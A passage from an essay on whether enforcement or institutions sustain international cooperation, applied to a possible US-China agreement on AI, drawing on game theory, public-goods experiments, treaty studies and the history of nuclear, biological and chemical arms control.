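If the prize for cheating rises from 5 to 50, the threshold becomes 47/49, or about 0.96. A side with a weight of 0.9, which was ample before, now gets 59 points from cheating and 30 from holding back. If a side discounts the future only because the relationship might end, the chance of it ending after each round has to be below about 4 per cent, compared with at most 50 per cent under the original prize.

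This calculation assumes that the cheated side can retaliate. A decisive advantage might remove that threat and let the cheat receive 5 points in every round. No weight on the future would then be enough to make cooperation worthwhile, because cooperating earns only 3 points per round. If cheating has only a chance *q* of bringing such an advantage, and otherwise leads to the usual 1 point per round, the threshold becomes 0.5 / (1 − *q*).

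| Situation | Weight needed on the next round |
|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 0.50 |
| Cheating has a 20 per cent chance of a lasting advantage | 0.63 |
| The rival notices cheating only after two rounds | 0.71 |
| The prize for cheating is 50 | 0.96 |
| Cheating has a 50 per cent chance or more of a lasting advantage | No weight is enough |

I think this is the most serious difficulty for institutionalists who want to apply their argument to AI.

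The threat of retaliation also fails to deter rushing if both sides believe that the race has a finishing line. Neither would fear retaliation in the last round, so both would rush then. Knowing this, they would have nothing to lose by rushing in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Institutionalists can reply that nobody knows how likely a lasting advantage is, and that a shared risk of disaster makes the prize worth less. They can also try to shorten each round. If inspectors would notice a breach within weeks, a cheat gains less before the other side responds. But even with favourable numbers, repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, and two sides that always rush can stay stuck in that pattern.

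### Institutions with no authority above them

In *The demand for international regimes* (1982), the American political scientist Robert Keohane argued that if conflict is the rule in world politics, lasting cooperation needs explaining. In his book *After Hegemony* (1984), he argued that the economic cooperation the United States had organised after 1945 could continue as American dominance declined, because governments find it easier to maintain an institution than to create one and value the information it gives them about each other.

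Keohane and Martin developed this argument in their reply to Mearsheimer. They accepted his picture of self-interested states under anarchy, but argued that institutions help such states by providing information, making bargaining easier and making commitments more credible. Information matters for security because realists expect states to plan for the worst when they are unsure of each other's intentions, and states with better information may not have to.

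Institutions can also help states choose between possible agreements. Washington and Beijing might both prefer some limit on the size of AI training runs to none, but each might want the limit that suits its own laboratories. An institution can make one option stand out, or show each side that the gains are roughly even over time. Keohane and Martin cite the political scientist Duncan Snidal, who showed that worries about relative gains have little effect on cooperation if more than two states are involved or if the absolute gains are substantial. Two countries dominate the contest over AI, so the case for cooperation there depends more on whether the absolute gains are substantial.

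Some of their evidence comes from oil pollution. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found that states' compliance with treaties depended on how the rules were written, and that new rules on ships' tanks dramatically reduced deliberate discharges at sea. Tank rules are easier to enforce than limits on discharges because inspectors can examine tanks in port, whereas captains can discharge oil where nobody sees them. The same governments with the same power can thus behave differently under different rules, which is hard to explain if institutions have no independent effect. But oil discharges don't threaten any state's survival, so this evidence may not apply to technologies that do.

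The Falklands War of 1982 is closer to the kind of case realists focus on. Britain wanted other countries to sanction Argentina, and its partners in the European Community did so. Keohane and Martin attribute this largely to the Community, which let members link the sanctions to a dispute over their budget contributions. Japan, outside the Community, refused at first and later took only minor steps. The comparison is imperfect because Britain's neighbours had other reasons to support it.

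Mearsheimer argues that institutions reflect the balance of power. He said that NATO had helped to keep the peace in the Cold War only because it expressed the balance between two blocs, and in 1990 he predicted that it might disintegrate without a Soviet threat. Five years later Keohane and Martin pointed out that it was expanding. They claim only that NATO's existence made a difference given the balance of power, not that it could have kept the peace under any balance. They also accept that institutions won't help two states whose interests are completely opposed, because their theory requires states to have something to gain jointly.

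### Why a winner might bind itself

A state that has just won a great war can limit its own power through institutions instead of simply giving orders. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) argues that the United States did this after 1945, which reassured weaker allies and made the order agreeable to them. He compares such institutions to domestic constitutions because they make differences in power matter less. This restraint can benefit the winner, which gives up some freedom while it is strong but spends less on coercion and keeps willing partners when it is weaker.

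Realists can reply that fear of the Soviet Union kept the allies together, and that a state can leave an institution when it stops being useful. The bargain also appeals only to a winner that expects to need other countries later, so a government that believed its lead in AI was permanent would have much less reason to make it.

### Punishment by exclusion

The legal scholars Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that law can be enforced without police. They use the term outcasting for denying rule-breakers "the benefits of social cooperation and membership", and find examples in medieval Iceland and the law of the Catholic Church. Their summary for the international law blog Opinio Juris, *Outcasting* (2011), uses the World Trade Organization as a modern case. The organisation cannot use force against a member that imposes an illegal tariff, but it can authorise the injured country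 to withdraw trade benefits in return.

This removes part of Austin's objection to international law, since a party that breaches a rule can suffer for it even if no superior punishes it. But the excluded party must want the benefits, and the others must be willing to withhold them, which often harms them too. The others must also agree that a breach occurred, as the groups in Weingast's model must. A small exporter that loses access to its main market suffers far more than a large economy that loses access to a small market.

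A powerful member can also weaken the body that decides who has broken the rules. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court, and by December 2019 the court had too few judges to hear new cases. The organisation could not exclude its largest economy without damaging the other members. A country that controlled the most capable AI systems might be even harder to exclude, because other countries would want access to those systems.

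## Do agreements hold better when violators are punished?

Retaliation and exclusion deter cheating only if somebody is willing to carry them out, and doing so usually leaves the punisher worse off. A purely selfish person would leave the job to others, and if everyone did that, cheaters would go unpunished. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested whether people behave this way by giving them money to share and the power to fine each other. Other researchers have studied the effect of penalties in treaties, where the evidence is closer to the case of rival states but much harder to interpret.

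### Talk, fines or both

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested Hobbes's claim that agreements need enforcement to hold. Groups of eight people shared a resource that worked like a fishery. In each round, everyone divided tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a common pool, which paid well until the group put too much into it. Putting a little more into the pool usually raised a person's own earnings but lowered the group's total. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine a fellow member, and some could do both.

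| Condition | Profit from the pool, as a share of the maximum | The same after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One conversation | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated conversations | 73% | 73% |
| One conversation, then fines that the experimenters introduced | 85% | 67% |
| One conversation, then fines that the group chose to have | 93% | 90% |

With fines alone, groups managed the pool somewhat better, but they spent so much on fining each other that they finished poorer than groups with no fines. A single conversation helped more, even though no one could enforce what was said. Groups that talked and then chose to have fines did best. They may have been more cooperative to begin with, since groups that talked and decided against fines earned only 56 per cent.

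So Hobbes was wrong that words alone do nothing. A fine also seems to work much better once people have agreed what it is for, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build the penalties first and look for agreement later. But the experiment doesn't support relying on talk alone either, and the self-governing communities that interested Ostrom and colleagues didn't rely on it. *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, a conference version of their paper, points out that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly organised their own monitoring and penalties without an outside authority.

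### Paying to punish strangers

People who share a fishery for years have a selfish reason to punish cheats, because a punished cheat may take less next season. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) tested whether people would punish without that reason. The experimenters put 112 people in groups of four for ten periods at a time. In some sessions the groups stayed together, while in others a computer reshuffled them every period, so a player had less than a 0.05 per cent chance of meeting the same three people next time.

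Each player in a group of four received 20 tokens per period and could keep them or put them into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group gained 0.6 overall. If everyone contributed everything, each player ended up with 4 × 20 × 0.4 = 32 tokens. If one player kept all 20 while the others contributed everything, that player ended up with 20 + 3 × 20 × 0.4 = 44 tokens and the others with 24 each. If nobody contributed, everyone had 20.

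In half of the periods, players could then punish each other. The first punishment point cost the punisher one token and removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that period. One point from each of the three contributors would cut the free rider's 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. But a selfish player among strangers would not spend even one token to punish him.

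Many players paid to punish others. Without punishment, between 53 and 75 per cent of players contributed nothing in the final period. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of the endowment. In groups that kept the same members and could punish, 82.5 per cent of players contributed everything in the last period, even though no later periods remained. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to cooperators' anger at free riders, who were punished more heavily the less they gave.

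Without punishment, contributions can decline even when few people in the group are cheats. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute a little less than the others. If, for example, everyone aims at 80 per cent of the previous round's average, a contribution of 10 tokens falls to about 1 after ten rounds. If AI laboratories each tried to be slightly less cautious than their rivals, their caution would decline in the same way.

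Two features of Fehr and Gächter's design make punishment look easier than it would be between states. Players saw exactly what everyone had contributed, so they could identify every free rider without effort. They also never learned who had punished them, so they could not retaliate against that person. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis let punished players retaliate. People then became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no punishment at all. This result may be more relevant to the United States and China, since both can retaliate. A state that responds to cheating only by ceasing to comply may be less likely to start a feud, because it merely withdraws a benefit.

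Punishment also takes time to do more good than harm. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in *The long-run benefits of punishment* (2008). Punishment left groups better off only in the 50-round games, because after a while the players rarely had to use it.

### Choosing to live under penalties

If penalties make people better off, people who understand this should be willing to accept them. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in 2006 by letting 84 participants choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group with sanctions and a group without. In the first round 37 per cent chose sanctions, but 93 per cent did in the last.

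The original experiment used only seven groups in one laboratory, which is weak evidence for a general claim. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, reports a repeat of the experiment in 2019–21 with 1,008 people in seven European countries, using the original software and instructions. Players again started each round with 20 tokens, which they could keep or contribute to a common project. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally within each group. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Members of the group with sanctions could spend these to punish or reward each other. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target, and each token spent on reward gave the target one. Without punishment, each player would end the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed fully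 and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Laboratory | Chose the group with sanctions, final round | Average earnings with sanctions | Average earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study (2006) | 93% | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Bologna | 81% | 48.0 | 41.8 |
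| Oxford | 64% | 42.6 | 41.3 |

Five laboratories met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. Oxford and Warsaw did not, because the difference in earnings there was too small to rule out chance. Oxford also had too few people choosing sanctions. Punishment by a minority was enough, since between 16 and 30 per cent of the high contributors punished across the seven laboratories.

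In every laboratory, people in the group with sanctions earned less during the first few rounds, and in Valencia they did not earn clearly more until after round ten. In Utrecht they averaged 38 tokens before round five, against 43 in the other group. People stayed or returned anyway, partly because the screen showed them how both groups were doing. Two governments that start to inspect and penalise each other might also do worse at first, without seeing any evidence that they would later do better.

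People who stayed outside the group with sanctions could neither draw on its project nor damage it. A country that stays outside an AI treaty, however, could go on building a system that threatens the members. The members would then have to deal with outsiders as well as cheats, and this experiment doesn't show how. It also doesn't isolate the effect of punishment, because members could reward each other too. An earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results from other studies) by Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange (2011) found that rewards raised cooperation about as much as punishments did. This fits Spinoza's view that hope of a greater good can make people keep a promise as well as fear can.

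### Penalties that backfire

People sometimes punish those who cooperate. For *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a game much like Fehr and Gächter's with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In some cities, players often punished members who had contributed as much as they had or more, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment or out of dislike for people who made them look bad. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 of the 20 tokens in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. Players punished cooperators more in places where surveys found weak norms against things like tax evasion and little confidence in the rule of law.

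Balliet and Van Lange (2013) pooled 83 studies from 18 societies and found that punishment raised cooperation more where people generally trusted each other more. Societies differ in many other ways, so trust may not be the cause. Still, the pattern weakens the argument that penalties can replace trust.

Taking the decision to punish away from the injured parties may help. In later experiments that Fehr helped to run, the punishment of cooperators almost disappeared when judges set the sanctions. This supports Hobbes's point that people judge badly in their own disputes. But the laboratory judges had all the facts, and the players could not ignore their decisions. A neutral body judging a dispute between the United States and China would probably lack both advantages.

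A penalty can also fail because it is too small. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six of the centres fined parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine in week 17. There was no such change at the four centres without fines.

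Gneezy and Rustichini's "A Fine Is a Price" gives one explanation for why more parents came late after day-care centres introduced a small fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now thought of themselves as paying for a service. Another explanation is that parents hadn't known how seriously the centres took lateness, and inferred from the small fine that it was not very serious. Either way, a weak penalty can be worse than none if it replaces a norm that was partly restraining people. A rich AI company fined a trivial sum for skipping a safety test might come to treat the fine as the price of skipping it. A fine larger than the gain from skipping the test would avoid this problem, as would withdrawing the company's permission to operate.

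### Language models in the same games

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) adapted one of these games for language models. Copies of the same model played together and chose between groups with and without sanctions. Some models reached and maintained high cooperation, while others cooperated less over time or kept to a fixed strategy whatever happened. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, cooperated much less than some simpler models.

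This is weak evidence about governments. The models had nothing to lose, the wording of the instructions can change how they play, and their training text probably includes descriptions of the human experiments. Developers have also replaced the models in the study with much more capable ones. The results matter more for the narrower question of how AI agents will treat each other if people let them bargain or manage shared resources. For that question, the study is a reason not to assume that better reasoning brings more cooperation.

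### What treaties have achieved

Laboratory experiments involve individuals playing for small sums, while treaties involve states. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and meta-analysed the 82 of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime affairs and security mostly had no measurable effect.

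Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the team, write in the policy brief *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that enforcement was the only design choice with the potential to improve treaties outside trade and finance. By enforcement they mean provisions such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies. Treaties with procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency did no better than treaties without them. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results in the data, including increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human-rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for ignoring them.

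This is the best statistical support for the security-first view. Before seeing the data, the team had planned to compare treaties by their enforcement mechanisms in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. But "potential" is a cautious word, and a comparison between treaties cannot show that adding penalties to a particular treaty would make it work. The result on transparency suggests that finding breaches achieves little if nothing happens afterwards. It isn't a reason to do without inspections, since states can't penalise a breach they haven't found.

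Even the successful treaties don't clearly owe their success to written penalties. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that enforcement provisions made a difference outside trade and finance but not within that area. Trade may need them less because each country can withdraw something the other wants. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, a 2015 article, contrasts this with human rights, where a government gains nothing by threatening to mistreat its own citizens if another mistreats theirs. According to the article, all states have an interest in each one keeping its disarmament commitments, which explains why disarmament treaties rely on independent inspection.

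Powerful states may also explain some of the success of trade treaties. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) find that hegemons (dominant powers) spur countries to make treaties, and that treaties tend to come before increases in trade between their signatories. Trade agreements could work partly because a dominant power backs them, even if their texts contain few penalties. This explanation fits the realist view, but it is little help with a treaty between the two strongest countries, because neither can be the hegemon for the other.

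Poirier and Hoffman report another result that fits the institutionalist view better. Studies found larger effects when they measured from the date countries signed a treaty than from ratification or the date it took legal force. Penalties can hardly explain an effect that comes before the treaty binds anyone, so Poirier and Hoffman suspect that negotiation itself changes how governments see their obligations. Governments might also sign when they have already decided to change course, in which case signing would only reflect that decision. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to do better, though the trend was only suggestive. This is mildly encouraging for a deal among a few AI powers.

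The pooled results provide the least evidence about security. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties have not been studied rigorously enough to show a benefit, and researchers cannot count the wars that a treaty prevented. Most treaties in such data also have dozens of members, whose average behaviour may reveal little about two rivals that each fear the other will gain a decisive advantage.

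### Can't comply or won't comply?

The usefulness of penalties depends on why states break treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their treaty obligations most of the time and seldom break them as a calculated choice. They said governments negotiate treaties that suit them and then follow them out of routine, interest and a sense of obligation. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous text, a lack of the money or control needed to carry out promises, or a need for more time. They favoured transparency, help in settling disputes and technical assistance over formal sanctions, which they thought were costly, hard to organise and usually ineffective.

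George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that compliance was high because most treaties ask for very little. A government that promises to do what it had already planned will comply without any threat of punishment. The paper defines a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties create a bigger temptation to cheat and so need bigger penalties.

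Suppose that when a state restrains itself by an amount *d*, it loses *d*² and its rival gains 3*d*. A state that cheats avoids the loss of *d*² but still gains 3*d* from its rival's restraint, so doubling the agreed restraint quadruples the advantage of cheating.

| Depth of the treaty, *d* | Gain to each state if both comply, 3*d* − *d*² | Extra gain from cheating, *d*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
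| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

A penalty of 0.3 would produce perfect compliance with the shallowest of these treaties but would do nothing for the deepest, which needs a penalty nine times as large as the shallowest does. An observer who looked only at the shallowest treaty might therefore conclude that penalties hardly matter. But the deepest treaty is worth less than twice as much to each side as the shallowest. If penalties are hard to arrange, the middle treaty may be the sensible one to aim for, since it secures most of the deepest treaty's gain with less than half the temptation to cheat.

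Later research offers some support to each side of this dispute. The finding that oversight and transparency made no measurable difference counts against Chayes and Chayes. So does evidence on the voluntary code for recruiting health workers from abroad that the World Health Organization adopted in 2010. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examines four rich countries four years later. Most of the officials and experts who answered reported no significant change in policy as a direct result of the code. These countries could easily have afforded to change their policies, so lack of capacity is not a good explanation.

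By contrast, Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, cite research in which governments improved their practices after reporting to human-rights monitoring bodies, even though those bodies cannot punish anyone. Hicks (2021) reviewed the evidence in *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties* and also found some benefit from continued dialogue, especially when campaign groups and individual governments took part. But Hicks found that outside pressure may help too, if states make trade preferences conditional on respect for rights or if campaigners' criticism worries investors.

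For AI, incapacity is the weakest part of Chayes and Chayes's argument, because the American and Chinese governments can control large data centres on their own territory. Ambiguity could still cause real trouble. If a treaty limited the size of a training run, a laboratory might train several smaller models and combine them, and its government could honestly believe this was allowed. Punishing that as cheating could wreck an agreement that a clearer definition would have saved. A serious limit on AI would also be a deep commitment in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because both governments would give up something they badly want.

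A deep treaty needs penalties, but that doesn't tell us which penalties work. *A meta analysis of determinants of success and failure* covers 37 studies of economic sanctions from 1985 to 2018. Scholars still had not agreed on how much the main factors matter, or even whether they help or hurt. One of those factors is how much the sanctioning country and its target trade with each other, which would be important in any attempt to sanction China or the United States.

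### Who signs in the first place

Countries choose which treaties to join, so it is easy to mistake the character of the members for an effect of the treaty. Researchers call this selection bias. Suppose 100 states consider a treaty banning a weapon. Fifty have no interest in the weapon, fifty intend to build it, and the treaty changes nobody's mind. If the treaty has no penalties, 45 of the uninterested states sign, along with 10 builders that want the good publicity. If it has penalties, the same 45 sign, but only 2 builders take the risk.

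| | States that sign | Signatories that build the weapon | Signatories that comply | States that build it in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty without penalties | 55 | 10 | 82% | 50 |
| Treaty with penalties | 47 | 2 | 96% | 50 |

The same fifty states build the weapon whether or not the treaty has penalties. Yet the treaty without penalties looks like a great success, because 40 of the 45 states that stay out of it build the weapon. Adding penalties seems to improve it further, since compliance among members rises from 82 to 96 per cent. Such comparisons can also understate the effect of penalties. If governments insist on penalties only where they expect a lot of cheating, treaties with penalties may have worse records even though the penalties help.

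Scholars disagree about how large this bias is. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade were less likely to restrict them. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the governments that accepted the rule were mostly those already inclined to follow it, so the rule did more to select governments than to change their behavior. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can do both. They also disputed von Stein's statistical method and argued that selection bias explained little of the difference between the two sets of results.

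Experimenters can avoid selection effects by randomly assigning people to play with or without punishment. Fehr and Gächter went further and had the same people play under both conditions. In Gürerk's experiment, people chose their own group, so selection may explain part of his result. It can't explain all of it, because nearly everyone ended up in the group with sanctions.

Nobody can assign treaties to the United States and China at random, and there aren't enough countries like them to allow a good comparison. If both kept an agreement on AI for five years, outsiders would still have to ask whether either had wanted to do what the agreement banned. But proposing inspections and penalties could help the two governments screen each other, because a state that means to cheat has more reason to refuse them than one that means to comply. A refusal wouldn't be proof, since a government might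 also refuse because it wants to protect military secrets, but its rival would learn something before giving up anything of its own.

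## What happened when states tried to control earlier dangerous technologies?

In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international inspection, with penalties for violators, but the Soviet Union would not accept the proposal. States later reached agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The cases in the table below differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of enforcement, but their details show where each agreement was strong and where it was weak.

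| | What states agreed | Who checked | What happened to violators | What resulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan (1946)** | Nothing | An international authority would have | The plan allowed no veto on punishment | A nuclear arms race |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)** | Five states may have nuclear weapons and other members may not | International inspectors | North Korea left and came under sanctions | Nine nuclear-armed states, far fewer than many people feared |
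| **Biological Weapons Convention (1972)** | No germ weapons | Nobody | The Soviet Union paid almost no price | A huge secret Soviet programme, and few others that are known |
| **Montreal Protocol (1987)** | An end to most ozone-destroying chemicals | Governments' own reports, and scientists who sampled the air | Conditional aid, with a possible loss of trade | Members stopped using nearly all of the chemicals |
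| **Chemical Weapons Convention (1993)** | No chemical weapons, and destruction of old ones | International inspectors | Syria lost its vote, and three states fired missiles at it | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria used gas |

### The Baruch Plan and the order of the steps

The American proposal was milder at first. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to take the plan to the United Nations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Baruch added mandatory inspections and the threat of sanctions.

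Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, called for punishment that was "immediate, swift, and sure". He thought a country that seized one of the international authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, so there would be no time for a long debate, and no great power should be able to veto the penalty. His plan would also have simplified inspection. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, a government would be in breach just by having one, and inspectors would not have to guess what it meant to do with it.

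The two governments disagreed about what should happen first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working and the penalties were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, according to a telegram from the American embassy in Moscow (Smith 1946). Hobbes's warning about whoever performs first applied to both governments. Baruch's sequence would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to foreigners while America still had the only bombs, and Gromyko's would have taken away the American deterrent before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. According to a US Energy Department history on OSTI, Washington was relying on that deterrent because it was sending its soldiers home while Soviet troops stayed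 in Europe.

The Soviet position did move a little. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that Stalin approved a call for international inspection bodies in November. But he wanted them within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A New York Herald Tribune report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* called this "a historic agreement". The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and it failed within weeks.

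Offering cooperation before demanding enforcement might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the plan's failure "overdetermined", and they think the American administration had also lost hope by mid-1946. The case is therefore weak evidence that demanding enforcement first wrecks an otherwise achievable deal.

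It is better evidence that security-first advice is hard to put into practice, because two rivals cannot build enforcement first until they agree on who will run it and who will be exposed in the meantime. Delegates privately called the ban on vetoes "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The ban could have made it lawful to punish the Soviet Union, but any punishment severe enough to stop it from building a bomb might still have meant war.

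### Inspectors and the spread of the bomb

By 1968 the two superpowers could destroy each other, but they still agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons to other states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted that some states already had nuclear weapons and forbade them to help others get any. All other members promised never to seek the weapons and had to accept safeguards (inspections and accounts of nuclear material), but they kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy (Gibbons, 2021). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the safeguards and can report a breach to the Security Council, although it cannot punish anyone.

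In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There are nine today. Three of them, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that no country has succeeded in making the bomb while under the treaty and its safeguards.

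That record could simply mean that countries with no interest in the bomb were happy to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this selection bias in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances, and compared members with non-members that looked very similar. They estimated that non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members.

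CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question. A government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide it, so two countries that look alike in the data may have different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such hidden differences would have to be large to reverse their result. Of the 13 earlier studies they listed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link.

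North Korea is the only country to have left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. In 1994 it agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two safer reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council's sanctions have made the country poorer without removing its weapons. Inspectors had detected the plutonium discrepancy, but nobody was willing to impose a penalty severe enough to change North Korea's behaviour, because its artillery could hit Seoul and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

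Sanctions may work better than this case suggests. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that the threat of American sanctions deters countries that depend on the United States from starting a weapons programme, so the countries that end up under sanctions are those with the least to lose. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection, both backed away from building nuclear weapons under American pressure in the 1970s. This supports the security-first view as long as the enforcer is much stronger than the country it is restraining, or supplies something the country can't do without.

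It also makes the treaty depend on the enforcers. The Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) credits past success partly to nuclear-armed states responding to threats together, and warns that the American-led order behind that unity is collapsing.

### Germs without inspectors, gas with them

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the treaty, but it set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, around the time the treaty came into force. Biopreparat was cover for a new germ-weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

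In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, but London and Washington pressed Moscow mostly in private because they did not want to upset other negotiations. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme in 1992. The case fits the argument of the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

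The lack of inspectors may also have left Soviet suspicions of the United States unchecked. Ken Alibek, once the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme. They had closed theirs after 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because President Nixon's advisers saw little use for germ weapons in a country with nuclear ones. If other Soviet officials believed what Alibek did, inspections might have reassured them as well as exposing their own violations. It is also hard to credit the treaty with much of other countries' restraint, since many of them may have shared the American view that the weapons were not worth having.

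The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their stocks and factories, inspectors visit them, and the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. By July 2023 members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. The United States finished last, 11 years after its final deadline. Other members tolerated the delay because inspectors could see that the work was under way and that it was slow and expensive. Chayes and Chayes had this kind of case in mind when they argued for patience.

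In August 2013 the Syrian government killed hundreds of people near Damascus with sarin, a nerve gas. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia then helped arrange a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Air strikes could hardly have removed that much poison safely, so the deal was needed, but Syria would probably not have accepted it without the threat of force.

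Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons program. In 2017 its forces used sarin again. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base that year, and with Britain and France it struck other sites in 2018. Reports of gas attacks then became much rarer, though by then the government was also winning the war with ordinary weapons. OPCW members took away Syria's vote in 2021. Inspectors got proper cooperation only from the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024.

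### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol had an easier task, since no country's survival depended on the refrigerants and other chemicals it restricted. At first it required members only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), but they later agreed to stop using them altogether. It also banned trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined. Poorer countries got about ten extra years to comply. A fund created in 1990 has paid out several billion dollars to help them replace their equipment.

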